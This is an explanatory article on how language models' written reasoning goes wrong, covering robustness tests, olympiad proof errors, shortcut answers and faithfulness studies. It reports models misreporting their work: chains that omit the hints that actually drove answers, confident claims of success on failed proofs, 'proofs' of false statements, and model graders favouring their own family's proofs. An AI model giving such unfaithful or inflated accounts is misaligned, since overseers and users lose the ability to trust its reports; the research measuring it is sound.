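# Flawed reasoning in language models and how its robustness compares with human reasoning

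## What is model-generated reasoning, and what would make it flawed or robust?

Model-generated reasoning is the intermediate steps that a large language model writes before giving an answer. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since 2022 researchers have known that these models answer mathematical and logical questions more accurately when they write out steps first, and since 2024 companies have trained models specifically to do so. Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as reasoning. The steps can be wrong even when the answer is right, they can have little to do with how the model reached the answer, and a small change to the problem can introduce errors. People also make reasoning mistakes, so any claim that models are unreliable raises the question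 of how well people do on the same problems.

### How a model comes to write out steps

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

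A model can go badly wrong when it has to answer immediately. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to get a car cleaned. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be cleaned. The test forced an answer straight after the question and compared the probability of "walk" with that of "drive". Six of the seven models favoured "walk" on all six phrasings of the question. Even in the model among these six with the weakest preference, "walk" was on average about nine times as probable as "drive".

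A reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. It helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, which may not be enough to solve a problem with several stages in the single token of an immediate answer. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result in calculating every later token. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay, traces the practice to a 2022 prompting trick in which users got better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems by giving a model worked examples or just telling it to think step by step.

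A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long reasoning chain before answering, with no special prompt. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first. In outline the training has two stages:

1. The model learns from text. Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its calculations, so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of writing. That writing includes textbooks, solved exercises and arguments.
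2. The model practises on problems with checkable answers. It writes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the token sequences in the successful attempts more probable. This is reinforcement learning. In its simplest form the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, and nobody grades the steps.

Mathematics and programming suit the second stage because answers are easy to check, for example by running the code. Through this training, the model acquires a learned procedure, which is a way of solving a kind of problem that nobody programmed. Because nobody wrote the procedure down, researchers mostly have to infer it from the model's outputs on carefully chosen problems.

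### The duck-egg problem

A single problem from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, can illustrate how reasoning goes right or wrong. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set to test language models. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day.

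The right answer here is 18, and most tests check only that. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that mathematics benchmarks, including very hard ones, typically score a single final value and require no correct argument for it, even though mathematics has valued proof since Euclid.

Step validity is a separate property that requires each step to follow from the problem and the steps before it. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), a paper on training models to generate reasoning text, prints a model's chain for the duck-egg problem that contains invalid steps but still reaches the correct answer of 18, so a marker who saw only the last line would give it full marks. The chain first adds 3 + 4 + 16 to get 23, a sum with no use or meaning here because the seven eggs are already among the sixteen. It then has Janet selling all 16 eggs, and equates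 those 16 with the eggs left over. Finally, it computes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and multiplies by two.

Answers and steps therefore combine in four ways. The chains below are shortened illustrations, and the one at top right condenses the *Quiet-STaR* example.

| | All steps valid | At least one step invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs; 9 × 2 = 18. Answer: 18 | Janet sells 16 eggs; 16 − 3 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18. Answer: 18 |
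| **Wrong answer** | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs. Answer: 9 | 3 + 4 = 6; 16 − 6 = 10; 10 × 2 = 20. Answer: 20 |

Valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions, but a model can still give a wrong answer after valid steps if it stops too early (giving nine, the number of eggs, when the question asks for dollars) or miscopies its own result. An answer can also be marked wrong because the answer key is at fault. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, traced a cluster of apparent reasoning failures to problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations had lost a clause that the solution depended on. The official answer no longer fitted the question, and the automated judge attributed the errors to the models.

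A chain of reasoning is faithful if its written steps determined the model's answer. A valid chain can still be unfaithful. The duck-egg problem has been public since 2021, so a model may have picked up the 18 from its training text and then written a correct subtraction that played no part in producing it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 into the chain of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and let it continue. The chain carried the error through to 20 dollars, but the model gave 18 as its final answer, so the written arithmetic can't have produced that answer. Across three sizes of R1, between 55% and 78% of the GSM8K problems with an inserted error ended with a right answer and the error still uncorrected in the chain. When the models' chains were left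 unaltered, a wrong conclusion was followed by a right answer in under 2% of problems.

Anyone with access to a model can score its answers, but the reasoning chains of the strongest models are harder to check. OpenAI has not shown raw chains since 2024, and according to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same policy. Detailed work on step validity and faithfulness therefore relies on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These models are often smaller, and the researchers Quanta interviewed, including critics of model reasoning, accepted that negative findings about them may not apply to the newest commercial products.

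### Measuring robustness

Robustness means keeping the same accuracy when a problem changes in ways that should not make it harder. Researchers call a deliberate change of this kind a perturbation, and the simplest measure of its effect is

robustness drop = accuracy on the original problems − accuracy on the altered problems.

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains eight variations of each of 1,319 GSM8K problems, including the one about Janet's duck eggs. One variation adds a distractor clause, which has no bearing on the answer. Janet also feeds two eggs to her parrot, but a neighbour gives her two to replace them, so she still makes 18 dollars. In another, she uses two eggs a day for a hair mask and nobody replaces them, so the right answer becomes (16 − 3 − 4 − 2) × 2 = 14.

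Suppose training has left a model with the procedure "subtract every number of eggs that Janet uses up, then multiply by the price". The model would solve the original problem and the hair mask version correctly. Its fault would show only on the parrot version, where it would answer 14. Researchers use altered problems because a sound procedure and a shortcut can give the same answers to every problem in the original test.

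GPT-4, a 2023 model and the strongest that Li and colleagues tested, scored 93.25% on the original problems and 85.58% on the variations, a drop of 7.67 percentage points. A drop means little without the accuracy it starts from. The small model LLaMA-2-7B dropped by only 5.3 points, from 13.42% to 8.12%, but lost a much larger share of its original accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore report the relative loss, which was 8% for GPT-4 and 39% for LLaMA-2-7B. The drop is also a net figure, because problems solved only in the original version are partly offset by problems solved only in the variation. GPT-4 solved both versions in 81.54% of pairs, which implies that it solved only the original in 11.7% and only the variation in 4%. Its answers therefore changed between right and wrong in about 16% of pairs, roughly twice the net drop.

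The weak part of the definition is the phrase "should not make it harder", because some alterations add work. The reader of the parrot sentence has to notice that the two quantities cancel, and the hair mask adds a whole operation. Li and colleagues say that their variations leave the inherent difficulty unchanged, and their human solvers scored slightly higher on the variations (98.75%) than on the originals (96.77%). Testing an alteration on people seems to be the best available way to check that it hasn't made the problem harder.

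### Sorting the failures

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, surveyed the scattered literature on such mistakes and proposed a common classification. They count as a reasoning failure any response that departs significantly from the expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. This is broad enough to take in a plain factual error. They then divide failures into three classes:

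- Fundamental failures come from the way models are built and trained, and turn up across many kinds of task. One example is the reversal curse: a model that learned "A is B" from its training text often fails to infer "B is A". Trouble with counting is another.
- Limitations in particular applications stay within a domain where people would expect competence, such as working out what another person believes, or solving physics problems.
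- Robustness problems appear when a model does well on a test and then changes its answers after a change that leaves the task the same, such as reordering multiple-choice options or renaming the variables in a piece of code.

A second axis is the kind of reasoning, which can be informal (everyday and social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics, code) or embodied (dealing with physical objects and space). A model that gets the duck-egg problem wrong because of the parrot has a robustness problem in formal reasoning.

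It may also have a fundamental one. Song and colleagues class cognitive biases as fundamental and include distraction by irrelevant information among them, but they also cite the same work on distractors under robustness. The classes describe different aspects of a failure (where it comes from, how far it spreads and what brings it out), so one mistake can belong to several. Most of the studies in the survey tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it is a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often they occur now.

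Failures are also hard to count by category. Beesetty defined a category called compositional collapse, in which a model mentions a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it, and had Claude Sonnet 5 look for it in the output of twelve models. Native speakers of eleven languages then judged 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with the automated judge almost perfectly on whether the answer was right (0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), but their agreement on whether the failure was a collapse was barely above chance (0.09). Two sets of human raters with the same instructions, however, reached 0.66 on collapse, and when the automated judge got those instructions word for word, its agreement with the second set rose to 0.64. A figure such as "60% of this model's errors are of type X" may therefore depend as much on the wording of the judge's instructions as on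 the model. The categories also overlap, with half of all failures showing evidence of more than one.

### Research mathematics and simple riddles

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A month later, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor et al., 2026) reported that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of well-known riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the same riddles after small edits removed the trick and left a plain question. Why do systems that can do original mathematics fail on questions that are, if anything, easier than the original riddles?

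Part of the explanation may be that the systems and test conditions differed. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models with extended reasoning switched off, and the car-wash test also left no room for a chain of reasoning, whereas OpenAI's model wrote a long one. But this difference doesn't fully explain the results. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) perturbed newer models during multi-turn scientific tasks. One kind of perturbation, applied three times, reduced progress on the task by about 21% for GPT-5.6 and 11% for Claude Opus 5, while four other kinds reduced it by less than 10% for either model. The newer models' fragility seems to depend heavily on the kind of perturbation.

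### Which humans?

"Human reasoning" can mean one person unaided, an expert, or people with paper, tools and colleagues, and the studies differ in which they use. The human participants in *The Riddle Riddle* were 100 adults from a university's volunteer pool, each working alone in a quiet room. The human solvers in *GSM-Plus* all had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a qualifying exam, so they were close to experts at school arithmetic. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares models with strong solvers on a website of computational puzzles. It notes that research mathematics, by contrast, takes days or weeks and often requires inventing new definitions before a problem becomes tractable.

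The word "model" is just as broad. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system built around Gemini 3.1 Pro that runs several lines of investigation in parallel, requires rounds of review and can use tools. In May 2026, the system solved 48% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, which was a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself solved 19%. The fair human counterpart to that system is a mathematician with colleagues and a computer. A model that has to answer at once is closer to a person answering without time to think, but the volunteers in *The Riddle Riddle* had no time limit. The gap that paper found between people and models therefore reflects, to some unknown degree, a difference in working conditions.

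## What errors appear in reasoning chains, and how often do they hide behind a right answer?

Proof-based mathematics competitions can't be marked on final answers alone, because there is often no final number to compare. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), one of the hardest high-school competitions in the United States. Testing began within hours of the problems' release.

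Each model attempted each problem four times. The solutions were marked by four graders who had each been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or a finalist in the selection for one. The competition publishes no marking scheme, so the graders wrote their own, with seven points per problem and partial credit for real progress. Two of them marked each solution independently. They read the finished proof, not the reasoning chain before it, and noted the first fault in each failed proof.

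Seven of the models averaged 2 points or less out of 42. Only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks, an attempt at the first problem by xAI's Grok 3. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 12.6 points (30%), ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.3), o3 (9.1) and o4-mini (8.0). These four got most of their points on the two easiest problems. Their scores may be slightly too high, since the May version of R1 came out after the problems were public and the graders did not mark these four fully blind.

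The models claimed success at the end of nearly every solution. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 conceded that it couldn't produce a rigorous proof. According to Petrov and colleagues, human contestants mostly fail by finding no solution, and they usually know it. A confident write-up from one of these models was therefore much weaker evidence of a correct proof than one from a human contestant.

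### The recurring errors

Problem 5 of the 2025 paper is short enough to show how a proof can go wrong. It asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (1 + 2^k + 1)/3, which gives 4/3 for k = 1, 2 for k = 2, 10/3 for k = 3 and 6 for k = 4. Odd values of k already fail here, and the right answer is all the even ones. The hard part is proving that an even k works for every n.

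Most of the examples below come from the graders' notes on the olympiad. Several others come from *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, by Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), a study of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems.

- Generalising from a few instances. A solver could check k = 2 and k = 4 for the first few values of n, see whole numbers each time and declare the matter settled. The answer would be right, with no proof behind it. Models often did this on the olympiad.
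- Misread conditions. QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly found that every even k works in problem 5. It also imposed a restriction that the problem doesn't contain, and ended with 2 as its only answer.
- Calculation slips. The original DeepSeek-R1 got a sum of binomial coefficients wrong. In Ren and colleagues' material, a model reported an exhaustive check that a certain number was prime, when the number is 23² × 1867.
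- Unjustified steps. Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one value of an index and then used it for all values. o3-mini often called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it.
- False assumptions. In the geometry problem, o3-mini took for granted that a certain point lay outside a circle, which was wrong.
- Omitted cases. Asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, a model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed the 81% and stopped. It never worked out the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it hadn't ruled them out.
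- Invented theorems. All four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts at problem 6 cited works that the graders could not find.
- Circular arguments. For the duck-egg problem, one would run: Janet makes 18 dollars at 2 dollars an egg, so she sells nine eggs, and nine eggs at 2 dollars make 18 dollars.
- Accepting a false premise. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, asked models to show that a certain equation has a nonzero solution when it has none. A missing premise causes similar trouble, because the model has to make up what the problem left out.
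- Dropping a line of attack too early. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking tried several strategies within one solution and pursued none of them far enough. Most models had the opposite fault, and often repeated one wrong strategy in all four attempts.
- Going on too long. A chain may keep rechecking an answer it has already reached, or never reach one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 22.7% of Ren and colleagues' questions without a response because its reasoning ran to extreme length.

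On the olympiad, the most common first error was faulty logic. Arithmetic was mostly correct, and the May version of R1 made no critical calculation errors. A calculator or computer algebra program would therefore have caught few of the mistakes.

### Olympiad proofs a year later

These scores went out of date within a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results from MathArena, a platform that tests models on new competitions as they appear and is run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. A different system, built on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. The official jury graded its solutions knowing that a model had written them.

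The problems change every year, and six are too few to rank models of similar strength. But the rise in the best score from 30% to 98% is too large to be explained by easier problems. Other models from early 2026 scored much lower: Gemini 3.1 Pro got 74.4%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 60.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. Some old faults also persisted in the weaker models. The graders found that proofs by the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B were often too short and left out important details.

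### Can models mark proofs?

Expert graders are scarce, so researchers would like models to do the marking. *Proof or Bluff?* tested three models as markers in early 2025, and they marked badly despite having the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked script. o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human markers gave them 0.9. Claude 3.7 was about as lenient. o4-mini came closer to the human marks overall but favoured OpenAI's models, and gave 12.8 points to proofs by OpenAI's o1-pro that human markers had given 1.2.

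A jury of three models marked the proofs for the 2026 USAMO, and people then reviewed every solution. The table gives the average marks, in percent, that *Beyond Benchmarks* reports for three models' proofs.

| Proofs written by | After human review | Marked by GPT-5.4 | Marked by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Marked by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 74.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
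| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 58.9 |

GPT-5.4 was almost exactly right about all three. The other two graders seem just as accurate on GPT-5.4's proofs, which had few faults to miss, but they gave Claude's proofs 19 and 12 points too many. A lenient grader makes larger errors when proofs have more faults, so some of the apparent improvement in grading since 2025 may come from marking better proofs. GPT-5.4's accurate marks for Claude's proofs suggest that much of the improvement is real. However, the reviewers started from scripts that the jury had already marked, which could have drawn their marks towards the jury's.

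### Proofs of false statements

Olympiads ask contestants to prove only true statements. A mathematician testing a conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, so a model that "proves" every statement it is given does more harm than good, because it will also "prove" false conjectures.

*BrokenMath* tested this with 504 problems from 2025 competitions. GPT-5-mini used the correct solution to write a false but plausible version of each problem, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad refined the wording and discarded versions that were meaningless or too easy to spot as false. One original problem was to prove that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. A model failed if it missed the flaw and wrote a proof anyway. GPT-5 did best of the ten models but failed on 29.0% of the problems, compared with 46.6% for o4-mini and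 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Another model judged the responses, which was easier than marking a proof, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of 250 responses.

Models failed more often on hard problems. On the proof questions, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it couldn't prove the true theorem behind each one, and still accepted 21.5% when it could. Models seem to fail partly because they take a request to prove something at face value. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before starting cut its failure rate by 34 percentage points. When Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, failure rates rose by as much as 15.6 points.

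MathArena has a harder version, BrokenArXiv, based on the abstracts of research papers that appeared between February and April 2026. Each statement is a claim from an abstract, altered so that it must be false if the paper is right, for example by reversing an implication. To pass, a model only has to call the statement false or report that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of the statements, GPT-5.4 on 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%. GPT-5.4, whose olympiad proofs were nearly faultless, thus presented supposed proofs of more than 60% of the false statements.

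We can't tell from these figures whether models have become more likely to accept false statements since GPT-5, because research statements are harder than competition problems and *BrokenMath* found more failures on hard material. Comparisons within BrokenArXiv are fair, and there the pass rate nearly doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The same two models were only three points apart on the USAMO, so the difference barely showed in their proof scores.

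### Right answers reached by shortcuts

Proof competitions measure how often whole arguments fail, but not how often flawed reasoning leads to a right answer. Measuring that requires checking the reasoning behind answers already marked correct. IneqMath, a 2025 benchmark of inequality problems, did this step by step. Ren and colleagues cite its finding that the accuracy of top models falls substantially when every step must be sound.

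Ren and colleagues instead checked whether the model derived each answer or reached it by a shortcut. They define a shortcut as guessing, searching numerically, trying candidates until one fits, or recalling an answer and checking it against part of the data, at a point where the problem called for a derivation. In one physics problem, the model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the tension, wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola, and added two lines of justification. The answer was correct, but the model had not derived it.

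Ren and colleagues' definition of a shortcut includes some solutions that contain no mistake. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and tried sequences of six primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, so a match proves the answer, and every step of the solution is valid. The thallium answer lacks this validity because the model's check did not rule out other salts. The shortcut rates below count both kinds, so they overstate how many right answers rest on bad reasoning.

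The main test used 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The figures for five of the models, in percent, were:

| Model | Right answers | Right answers without a shortcut | Share of right answers that used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 38.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 11.0 |
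| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 40.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 44.1 |

GPT-5.5 gets the most final answers right but falls behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when solutions that use shortcuts don't count. Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. They appeared in 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems, whether right or wrong. Among the strongest versions of each model family, the rate rose to 16.1% on contest problems and 26.3% on Humanity's Last Exam.

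These figures come from a majority vote of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2), none of which judged its own work. When one of the three had written the solution, a shortcut counted only if both of the others found it. This stricter test probably makes Gemini's 8.2% too low. Ren and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of 21 experts with doctorates, who had labelled 300 solutions, and the two groups agreed 75.4% of the time. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean.

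The panel probably undercounts shortcuts overall, as Ren and colleagues conclude when they call their rates lower bounds, though this is less certain for the models with the lowest rates. The two error rates alone don't show an undercount. If a fifth of all solutions used shortcuts, a panel with this record would flag about 26%, which is too many. But the sample contained an unusually large share of solutions that an earlier automatic judge had flagged, and those are the most likely to produce false alarms. When Ren and colleagues corrected the earlier judge's own figures for this, its estimates for the three strongest models at that stage rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from roughly 21% to 38% in chemistry.

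In a check that depends less on exact rates, Ren and colleagues told three of the models not to use the listed shortcuts and let them say when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Right answers fell from 41.5% to 38.3%, but right answers without a shortcut barely changed, from 34.7% to 34.8%. If the models could have derived the answers they had been guessing, the second figure should have risen. A stricter prompt, which made the models commit to a plan in advance, lowered right answers to 33.3% but also reduced the number of properly derived ones.

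Newer model versions mostly take fewer shortcuts. On a common set of hard questions, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5% with GPT-5.1 to 37.0% with GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% with 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Each family had a different judge, so comparisons between families mean little.

Looking for invalid steps does not pick out the same solutions as looking for shortcuts. Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker on 226 solutions with right answers. It found no errors in 14.7% of the solutions with shortcuts, because a numerical search done correctly contains no wrong step. It also reported slips in 53.0% of the solutions without shortcuts. That figure probably mixes real slips with false alarms, and people would again have to read the steps to separate them.

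### Valid steps, wrong answer

In the opposite case, every step in the chain is right but the final answer is wrong. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found examples with their Novel Operator Test, which uses logic simple enough for a program to check each step. Each problem defines an operator by listing its result for every pair of true or false inputs, and the model must find the value of an expression such as (A TARN B) TARN C. Some operators are familiar, such as AND, and others have invented names, such as TARN, which gives true only when both inputs are false.

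Many of the errors came from answering without writing out the steps. On expressions with two TARN operations, GPT-4o answered in about 5 tokens and got 36% right. On harder expressions with three operations, it wrote out about 320 tokens of working and got 98% right. When asked to show its work on the two-operation expressions, it got 100% right.

On expressions with seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, its working was correct through the seventh step and arrived at "true", but it answered "false". It never worked out "false" and then answered "true". Rao and colleagues put each of the 31 chains into a new conversation and asked what the last step had produced, and the model gave the right value every time. The errors therefore can't come from failing to work out the logic or to read the result. They suggest that the model leans towards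 "false" as uncertainty builds up over a long expression.

This may be specific to one model. GPT-4o and o3-mini made no errors on the same seven-operation problems, and Claude's errors nearly disappeared at eight operations, which makes length an unlikely explanation. The prompt may also have contributed, since it asked for only "True" or "False" but the model wrote about 350 tokens. On a second set of 300 problems, the usual prompt produced 34 errors of the same kind, while a prompt with a blank for each step and for the final answer produced none.

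## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned its way to "true" and then answered "false", readers could see the mismatch. Usually the chain of thought and the answer agree, and reading the chain can't settle whether it produced the answer. Researchers therefore either plant a hint in the question and check whether the chain mentions it, or alter or delete part of the chain and check whether the answer changes.

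### Planting a hint

On the duck-egg problem, a hint test would run like this:

1. The researcher asks the question and records the answer, 18.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint towards a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is 20.
3. If the model now answers 20, the hint probably caused the switch, because the rest of the question is the same.
4. The researcher reads the second chain. If it reaches 20 by miscounting the muffins and never mentions the professor, it has left out what made the difference.

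Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put superficial cues into prompts (a set of worked examples where option A is always right would be such a cue) and found that models could give the cued answer and justify it on other grounds. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned its use of hints in its chain of thought 25% of the time, according to Basu and Chakraborty's *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of cases, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later hint study of open-weight models.

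*Lie to Me* reports 74.8% for R1, almost twice as much, but it used different questions, different hints and a different way of classifying the chains. Changing the classifier alone raised the share of all chains in the study that counted as faithful from 69.7%, with Claude Sonnet as the judge, to 82.6%, with a combination of keyword patterns and a second model. A rate from a hint test therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so rates from different studies don't belong in one ranking.

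The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In *Lie to Me*, mentions of the hint appeared in 93.0% of the chains from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B but in none of its final answers. The figures were 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and 99.3% and 79.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. These figures are rough because they come from keyword matching, but the gaps for the first two models are too wide for that to matter much. Users of commercial models with hidden raw chains are in the position of someone who reads only the final answer.

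A chain that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than misleading, since no chain lists everything that influenced it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested this by sampling many chains per question and checking whether at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model Gemma-3-4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 chains close to 90% of the time, although two other models stayed below 50%. For two other kinds of hint, extra chains made almost no difference. Even a 13% chance of a mention in each chain would give an 89% chance of at least one mention across 16 independent chains, and a user normally reads only one chain.

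People also leave out causes when they explain their choices. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. They were making a quick choice, not working through a calculation, so the study is more comparable to the hint test than to tests of individual steps.

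### The same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same fault without planting artificial hints. They generated 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. The questions in each pair differ only in the order of the two things compared, so the correct answer to exactly one of them is yes.

In one pair of questions, the first is whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second is whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, and its chain of thought printed in the paper correctly places the river in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. By the same reasoning, the answer to the second question is yes, but the model answered no 126 times out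 of 200. The reason given in the printed chain of thought is that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

To separate this from ordinary mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points over ten answers to each.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no, by at least 5 points, across all the questions about that kind of comparison.
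- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against the lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude Haiku 3.5 (7.42%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (6.54%). Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Without that reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84%. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens increased the rate slightly, because the model made up grounds for a yes or no on some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

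Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording may instead lead a model to recall different facts. But they found that the models' internal calculations already contained some information about the lean before the chain began. When they drew many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the unfaithful pairs on average still met the conditions, so about a quarter of the cases in those models may have been due to chance. The rates are far lower than in hint tests, but the criteria are strict and nobody had supplied a wrong answer for the model to adopt.

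### Deleting and altering steps

Both of these tests can show that a chain left something out, but not whether the steps it included had any effect. To find that out, researchers have to edit the chain. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains short after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model had probably in effect settled on it before writing the second half. They caution that such reasoning can still be faithful, since a model that would have answered 18 anyway may write down exactly the subtraction that led it there. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports this caution. It found that when models already strongly favoured one answer, they mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain, while unfaithful chains were more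 common when they had no strong preference.

Basu and Chakraborty instead deleted one step at a time from the written reasoning of ten large models and six small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the duck-egg problem in two steps, a subtraction and a multiplication, and still answered 18 when either was missing. The very small Qwen3-0.6B answered 32 without the subtraction step, which is what Janet would earn from all 16 eggs. On up to 500 GSM8K problems, deleting a step changed Claude's answer 4.8% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2's 3.6% of the time, versus an average of 55% for the small models. On medical questions, it changed Claude's answer 1.7% of the time.

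Basu and Chakraborty's test does not establish their claim that the steps of most large models are decorative. After a step is deleted, the model can still read the question and redo the missing subtraction. The test therefore shows that the model can replace the step, but the model may still have used the step when it was there. Basu and Chakraborty also found that a single step on its own was usually enough to recover the answer, but a model that can solve the problem from the question alone would pass that test too.

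Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered steps instead of deleting them. They nudged the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, which shows whether the model needs the step, and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too, which shows whether the step can lead to the answer without their support. The score of a step is the average size of the two changes:

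score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

Suppose changing "= 9" to "= 10" in the duck-egg chain lowers the probability of the answer 18 from 0.99 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16.

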